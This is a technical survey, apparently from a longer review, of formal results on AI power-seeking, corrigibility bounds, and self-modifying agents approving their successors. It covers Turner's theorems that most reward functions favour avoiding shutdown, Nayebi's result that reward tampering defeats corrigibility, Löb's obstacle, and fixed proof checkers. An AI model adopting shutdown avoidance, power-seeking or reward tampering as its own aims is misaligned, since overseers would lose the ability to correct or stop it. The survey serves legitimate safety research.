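| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is optimal in four of the six cases, and this holds for any three different values. The proof swaps rewards instead of actions. Whenever death is the best outcome, swapping its reward with the cherry's makes survival optimal. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so survival is optimal for at least as many reward functions as death is.

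Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour $a$ over $b$ if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour $a$ as favour $b$. They prove that this holds if the options after $a$ contain a copy of the options after $b$, subject to some conditions on which states each action can reach. It follows that, for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, provided shutdown is a single permanent state and the agent could settle in other states instead.

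They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best discounted score from $s$ under the reward function $R$. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of $1/2$. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of $2/3$, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

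An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one example, one action leads to a state with power $3/4$ and another leads to a state with power $2/3$. The second action is still twice as likely to be optimal, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

These theorems cannot be strengthened from "most" to "all", since two of the six reward functions in the table favour the ghost. They are also consistent with Theorem 1, because a designer who rewards waiting has deliberately chosen an exception. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, so the members of an orbit are not equally likely in practice. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

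### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and makes some outcomes more likely than others. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if some permutation turns every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. If $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the table $n$ is 2, because one can swap the ghost's value with either the cherry's or the apple's.

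A training algorithm can be such a procedure, with the reward function as its parameter and the trained policy's behaviour as its outcome. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key and another room contains a sword. Suppose an algorithm explores well enough to find both, and the player gets a reward for each item it holds at the end. If the key is worth more than the sword, the trained policy may stay in the first room. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave. DQN, an older algorithm, doesn't learn to leave the first room under any such reward, so it is not retargetable in this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable.

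### Objections to counting

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that these theorems do not support fears of an existential catastrophe, because avoiding shutdown falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) finds that even randomly chosen desires create a bias towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance. But Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

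Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then avoid the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. The objection that a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states alike, and so treat them as one, implies that counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. That would also weaken the argument about shutdown, which relies on the same kind of count.

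The example with the key and the sword suggests a partial reply, because in it Turner and Tadepalli permute the values of the items rather than the values of every possible screen. If an agent's reward does not distinguish between the states of Dreamland, those states together add only one option. However, the number of options then depends on which features a trained agent responds to, which the theorem does not determine.

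Another objection is that an agent pursues its own values, not rearrangements of them. We can infer what to expect from the count only if training could have produced the rearranged values about as easily as the actual ones. This is a reasonable assumption for someone who knows nothing about the agent's objective, but much less reasonable for a developer who chose the objective and tested the result.

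*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that the theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions about goals, in particular that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. It replaces these assumptions with a more general framework from decision theory and shows that power is still useful for a wide range of goals, though how useful depends on how one defines power.

### Systems that only approximate their objective

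The main weakness of a theorem about optimal policies is that nobody knows whether a trained system belongs to the class. Turner and Tadepalli point out that rewards shape a network during training but do not ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An assistant trained on the five-part objective might similarly learn to wait only when a decision resembles those in its training data.

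Theorem 2 extends the one-round result to assistants that are nearly optimal. It bounds the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or incurs a caution penalty by

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\bigl(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\bigr).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the gap between the assistant's expected score and the best possible score, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned version of the objective. The example weights have margins of 1, 3 and 1, so the first factor is $7/3$. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1%, the combined error must be below about 0.0043, on an objective that spans roughly 30 points.

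This is difficult to verify. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories. A learned objective that is wrong by 10 points on one history in a million has a mean-squared error of only 0.0001, but its largest error is 10, and an assistant that maximises it has a reason to seek out that history. Measuring $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ requires knowing the best possible score. Directly measuring how often the assistant fails to wait would be easier, though such tests cover only the situations tried.

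The bound becomes much weaker when the game has several rounds. Theorem 3 multiplies the error by $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t}$ for a game of $T$ rounds. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, within the range where suitable weights exist, this factor is about 540 billion for ten rounds. A violation in the tenth round lowers the discounted score so little that a policy can commit one and still be nearly optimal.

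The theorem's other bounds are also weak. Over 100 rounds, its upper bound on the probability that the gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1, exceeds any given level is at least 99.5%. The guarantee of a net benefit to the human requires the expected task score in every safe round to equal $B$, the highest possible value, and allows no error.

All three theorems also assume that the assistant cannot tamper with its rewards. Nayebi proves that if an agent can take an action that replaces all later rewards with a very high constant, no single reward function can make it corrigible in every environment. The weights combine the five parts of the objective into a single number, so the same proof would cover it if the game included such an action. If an attacker has already altered the assistant, the undecidability result about arbitrary programs applies instead.

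*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes a theorem that extends the comparison of power between states to policies within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. The theorem does not determine what such a policy does in a particular case. For example, if the apple is worth 10 and the ghost 9.9, a policy within 0.2 of optimal may still choose the ghost.

An agent's limited knowledge can reverse which of two states gives it more control. Turner and colleagues describe a state with three possible outcomes, two of which require finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. An optimal policy can reach all three, but an agent that learns by trial and error will find only one. That agent has more control in a state with two outcomes that are easy to reach.

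## An agent that must approve every successor

An agent that can edit its own code may replace its policy, and a proof about the old policy then no longer applies. One remedy is for each agent in the sequence to approve its successor before handing over control. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this the tiling agents problem and credit it to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The name refers to a property that repeats from one agent to the next, like a tile across a floor.

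A more capable successor is useful because it finds actions that the agent would have missed, so the agent cannot list everything its successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions. To do this, the agent needs an argument that covers every action the successor might choose.

### The Gödel machine

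Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. It begins with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function, which scores how well things go. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

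The agent then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher. The option to keep searching includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so running an accepted rewrite is better than waiting for another.

Schmidhuber's theorem to this effect assumes that the axioms are consistent. In general, it also requires the machine's comparisons of utility to be true, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to the usual axioms of arithmetic does not produce a contradiction.

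A rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible drawbacks is easy to justify. Rewrites that affect how the machine makes later changes are harder. Schmidhuber points out that a proof of such a rewrite's usefulness must also account for all the later self-modifications it affects. The machine therefore has to reason about what its successors will do with the proofs they find.

Recent self-improving agents mostly rely on tests instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. They select changes by estimating how much further improvement each change will lead to, and find that an agent's benchmark score can predict this poorly.

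### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ has a proof of $\varphi$". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

The formula $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Even a reliable system can prove this formula only for statements $\varphi$ that it already proves. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it when $\varphi$ is "0 = 1".

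The proof uses three facts that *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- **Necessitation:** if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\Box\varphi$.
- **Axiom K:** $T$ proves $\Box(\varphi \rightarrow \psi) \rightarrow (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\psi)$.
- **Axiom 4:** $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$.

It also uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$, for which $T$ proves $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Then:

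1. $T$ proves $\psi \rightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, by the definition of $\psi$.
2. $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$, by necessitation and two uses of axiom K.
3. $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$, because axiom 4 supplies $\Box\Box\psi$.
4. $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, by the assumption about $\varphi$.
5. $T$ proves $\psi$, because step 4 is the condition that defines it.
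6. $T$ proves $\Box\psi$, by necessitation, and therefore $\varphi$, by step 4.

A logic can avoid the theorem only by giving up one of these ingredients. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid it. Several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences.

### Why an agent cannot trust its own kind of proof

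Suppose an agent and its successor both use $T$, and each takes an action $b$ only after finding a proof in $T$ that $b$ is safe. The agent tries to approve the successor as follows:

1. If the successor takes $b$, it has found a proof that $b$ is safe, so $\Box\,\text{safe}(b)$ is true.
2. The agent wants to conclude that $\text{safe}(b)$ is true.
3. For this it needs $\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{safe}(b)$. It cannot predict the successor's choice, so it needs this for every $b$.
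4. If $T$ proved all these formulas, then by Löb's theorem it would prove $\text{safe}(b)$ for every $b$, including the unsafe actions.

If $T$ proves only true statements and at least one action is unsafe, the agent cannot complete this argument. The argument fails even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent, because the copy also relies on proofs in $T$.

Requiring a proof for every change also excludes changes that are safe but not provably safe. One participant in the forum discussion *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* suggests this restriction is acceptable. A reply calls the proposal the obvious starting point and explains that the Löbian obstacle is a different problem. Even if an agent is willing to miss some good successors, the obstacle can prevent it from approving any that reason as it does.

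### Successors that use weaker systems

An agent can trust proofs in a system weaker than its own. Start with a system $T_0$, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom "if $T_n$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for every sentence $\varphi$. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. Each successor can prove less than its maker, and the chain cannot continue this way past $T_0$.

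According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's logical strength falls below a chosen level. But an endless chain can lead to procrastination. Suppose the goal is to press a button eventually. If each agent can prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, each may leave the job to the next, and none ever presses it.

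Parametric polymorphism instead lets every agent use the same system, with an unspecified whole number $\kappa$ in it. The system contains the rule

$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and the system proves } \varphi(\kappa), \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa - 1).$$

Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove "the next $\kappa$ steps are safe". A successor that takes over after one step will have proved the same sentence. By the rule, its maker can conclude that the $\kappa - 1$ steps after the handover are safe. If the maker also checks its own step, it has proved that all $\kappa$ steps are safe. When $\kappa$ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can repeat the argument because its proof system is no weaker than its maker's.

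The drawback is that an agent never proves safety for unlimited time. It cannot even prove that $\kappa$ is greater than 0, because it could then prove its own system consistent, which Gödel showed to be impossible. Someone outside the system can show by induction on $\kappa$ that, if the basic axioms are true, the system's theorems are true whatever number $\kappa$ stands for, so the agents stay safe for any number of steps. A commenter in *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* notes that agents of this kind never discover anything about $\kappa$, so they never reach a point where they have to stop.

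Another limitation is that neither type of agent discussed looks for the best available successor. The discussion describes satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, as the first agents that provably approve agents like themselves. Next came "meliorizers", which only improve on a fallback policy.

### Limiting the length of proofs

Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length. Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "$T$ has a proof of $\varphi$ with at most $k$ symbols". For any fixed $k$, $\Box_k\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ can be proved in $T$ by checking every text of at most $k$ symbols. If one of them is a proof of $\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. Otherwise, $T$ proves that $\Box_k\varphi$ is false. An agent could therefore trust a successor that uses only proofs of at most $k$ symbols. But the number of texts grows exponentially with $k$, and the agent would have to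 do all the successor's possible reasoning in advance.

Andrew Critch's 2019 bounded version of Löb's theorem rules out a general argument that would avoid this work. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the theorem for a family of sentences $\varphi_k$. If $T$ proves that $\Box_k\varphi_k \rightarrow \varphi_k$ for all $k$ above some threshold, then for all sufficiently large $k$, $T$ has a proof of $\varphi_k$ with at most $k$ symbols. So if $T$ could prove in general that bounded proofs of $\text{safe}(b)$ are reliable, it would again prove $\text{safe}(b)$ for every $b$. Critch assumed that $T$ can verify a proof of length $\ell$ with a proof of length proportional to $\ell$, but the 2026 paper shows that a length polynomial in $\ell$ is enough.

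The same theorem can help two programs cooperate. In the paper's example, a program called DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most $k$ symbols that its opponent will cooperate. When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both copies find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion is true. Bounded Löb then implies that such a proof exists for large enough $k$. This works because finding the proof causes the programs to cooperate, whereas finding a proof that an action is safe does not make the action safe.

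### Probabilities instead of proofs

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might be 99% confident that its successor's reasoning is reliable without proving it. But if each handover had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that 100 handovers would all succeed would be about 37%.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves what it describes as basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The results also assume that the environment is fair, meaning that it rewards an agent for its actions, not for how its code works.

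In a fair environment, an agent that chooses its entire policy at once never gains by modifying itself. The proof is short because, for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy has the same outward behaviour without it, and both have the same expected utility. But this agent has already planned its response to every observation, so it does not have to trust a successor it cannot predict.

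An agent that chooses one action at a time may have a reason to change itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is probably red, it will press red and earn at most $5. It could earn $10 by rewriting itself to choose a single policy for both presses.

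Theorem 3 covers agents that choose one action at a time, but its five assumptions rule out such problems. One is that a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot lead to further modifications. Another is that the agent values its best future action at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that action was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

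The proof also needs a way to assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues found a consistent way to do this in 2013, but no practical computer could use it. Demski and colleagues hope to build on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Logical induction does not yet support a suitable version of their decision theory.

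Even a complete result of this kind would show only that the agent has no incentive to change, so an agent with a harmful objective would keep that objective.

### A checker that the agent cannot rewrite

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Suppose an agent connected to the gated counter can change everything except the gate. The induction proof for the counter covers every policy, including every successor's, so the agent can use it to approve all successors, however they reason. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof doesn't assume that a successor's conclusions are true.

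*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a working system with a similar design. Its agents can rewrite their tools, their workflow and the code that produces proofs. A fixed program outside their control uses Lean to check their proofs. If this program and Lean are correct, no rewrite can get an invalid proof accepted. The system does not check whether the rewrites are safe in other ways.

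When a property is too complicated for a simple gate, a fixed checker can require each update to come with a proof that the new program has the property. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study what such a checker must miss. In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, and an update is an improvement if it raises the score. No gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject every other update. As in Pérez-Acle's proof about time limits, a program can run the gate on its own code and then output whatever makes the verdict wrong. This limit still holds if the gate uses randomness (with a bounded error rate) or its code is kept secret.

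If its proof system is sound, a gate that accepts only proved improvements never accepts an update that isn't an improvement. But like Pérez-Acle's rulebooks, the gate is incomplete, and it misses infinitely many improvements. An algorithm can list the updates the gate accepts, but no algorithm can list all the improvements and nothing else. If the gate missed only finitely many, adding them to the first list would produce exactly that algorithm.

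A gate that uses tests with a time limit has a different weakness, because it can approve updates that leave the program able to solve fewer tasks. In an example from Moser and colleagues, the original program can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test. Each update makes the program fast on one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. A proof about what the program can solve given unlimited time would avoid this problem, though the proven property could still be a poor measure of what people want.

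### Does a certified system have to stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an algorithm can certify continued safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. In the model, an update rule turns the code of any program into the code of its next version. The next version's behaviour must depend only on the current version's behaviour, not on how its code is written. The rule must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and its next version must be unsafe too.

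By Theorem 7, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem because preserving that status is a property of the function a program computes, and some functions have this property while others do not.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about systems that keep changing does not follow. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and each update removes its outputs for all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next update, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" correctly predicts whether a program known to be safe will remain so. According to the paper's Corollary 4, no algorithm can do this. The only difficulty in this example is determining which programs are safe now.

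A certified system can also keep changing forever. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with 0, 1, 2 or 3. The next version answers 0 to input 0, and answers each later input $n$ with the square of the old version's answer to $n-1$. This rule satisfies all the theorem's assumptions. For instance, a program that always answers 2 is safe, but its next version sometimes answers 4.

Now suppose the first program answers 1 to input 0 and 0 to every other input. The next version answers 1 only to input 1, the one after that only to input 2, and so on. No two versions behave alike, but 0 and 1 are their own squares, so a one-line induction proves that every version is safe.

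Under the same rule, other starting programs are hard to judge. One such program answers 2 on input $n$ if a machine $M$ halts within $n$ steps, and 0 otherwise. It is safe now, but its next version is safe only if $M$ never halts. So no algorithm can predict the outcome for every safe program, though someone could still certify a particular system that never stops changing.

A rule that requires checked proofs gives a more general counterexample. Suppose a fixed checker replaces the current program only when it receives a new one with a valid proof of safety. If the initial program is safe and the proof system never proves an unsafe program safe, then every later version is safe by induction, and the updates can continue forever. Theorem 7 does not apply to this rule because two programs with the same behaviour may have different successors if only one supplies a proof.

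Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply when the update rule allows only a fixed set of changes, but describes proof-carrying code as repeated certification with no general guarantee, and argues that separate certificates never certify the whole process. Here the induction does combine them into a certificate for the whole process, as long as the checker stays in place and the system runs new code only after the checker approves it. Gumbau Mezquita rightly warns that a system that runs new code before the check finishes will act without a certificate for a while.

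The paper also argues that supervision by other AIs leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor must itself be a general, self-modifying system. A proof checker is neither general nor self-modifying. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it requires great intelligence. Another theorem in the paper shows that a verifier that observes outputs on only finitely many inputs can approve an endless series of unsafe programs. This limits testing, but it does not affect a verifier that reads the code and a proof, because a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

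If the agent tried to replace the fixed checker with one that used an equally strong or stronger proof system, the old system could not prove the new one sound. People would have to decide whether to trust the replacement.

### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

People who trust a system can sometimes prove things that the system itself cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, turn this into a theorem. They use three strict definitions:

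- **Safe:** the system never gives a false answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people assume that the system is safe.
- **AGI (artificial general intelligence):** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can solve it with a probability above zero.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, the system $A$ is deterministic, always outputs an answer, and has to determine whether a program always halts. Let $G$ be a program that runs $A$ to check whether $G$ itself always halts. $G$ then runs forever if $A$ outputs yes, and halts immediately if $A$ outputs anything else.

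If $A$ answered "yes", it would be wrong, so a safe $A$ never does, and $G$ therefore always halts. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is safe can follow this short proof and see that the correct answer is "yes", but $A$ cannot give that answer. A "no" would also be wrong, so $A$ has to answer "don't know". The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to halt.

A version for finite problems resembles Pérez-Acle's result about time limits. Any safe, deterministic system that runs for fewer than about $T$ steps must answer "don't know" about some program, even though a short proof shows that the program does not halt within $T$ steps. The length of this proof does not depend on $T$.

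Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the definition of safety to let the system give probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.25. For any such system that always halts, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system never gives an answer about it.

The human's advantage comes from the assumption that $A$ is safe. If this assumption is false, the proof that $G$ halts fails. Another AI system that made the same assumption could give the same proof, so the theorem does not identify an ability unique to humans. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to show that human reasoning is superior. Extending $A$ to handle $G$ does not remove the limit, for the same reason that adding $q$ to a rulebook does not complete the rulebook.

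The definitions limit what the theorem implies in practice. A system that always answers "don't know" counts as safe, and so does one that gives truthful instructions for causing harm. A system does not count as an AGI if it misses even one problem that people can solve, including an artificial problem about its own answers. Such a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that less strict definitions may be enough for many real applications.
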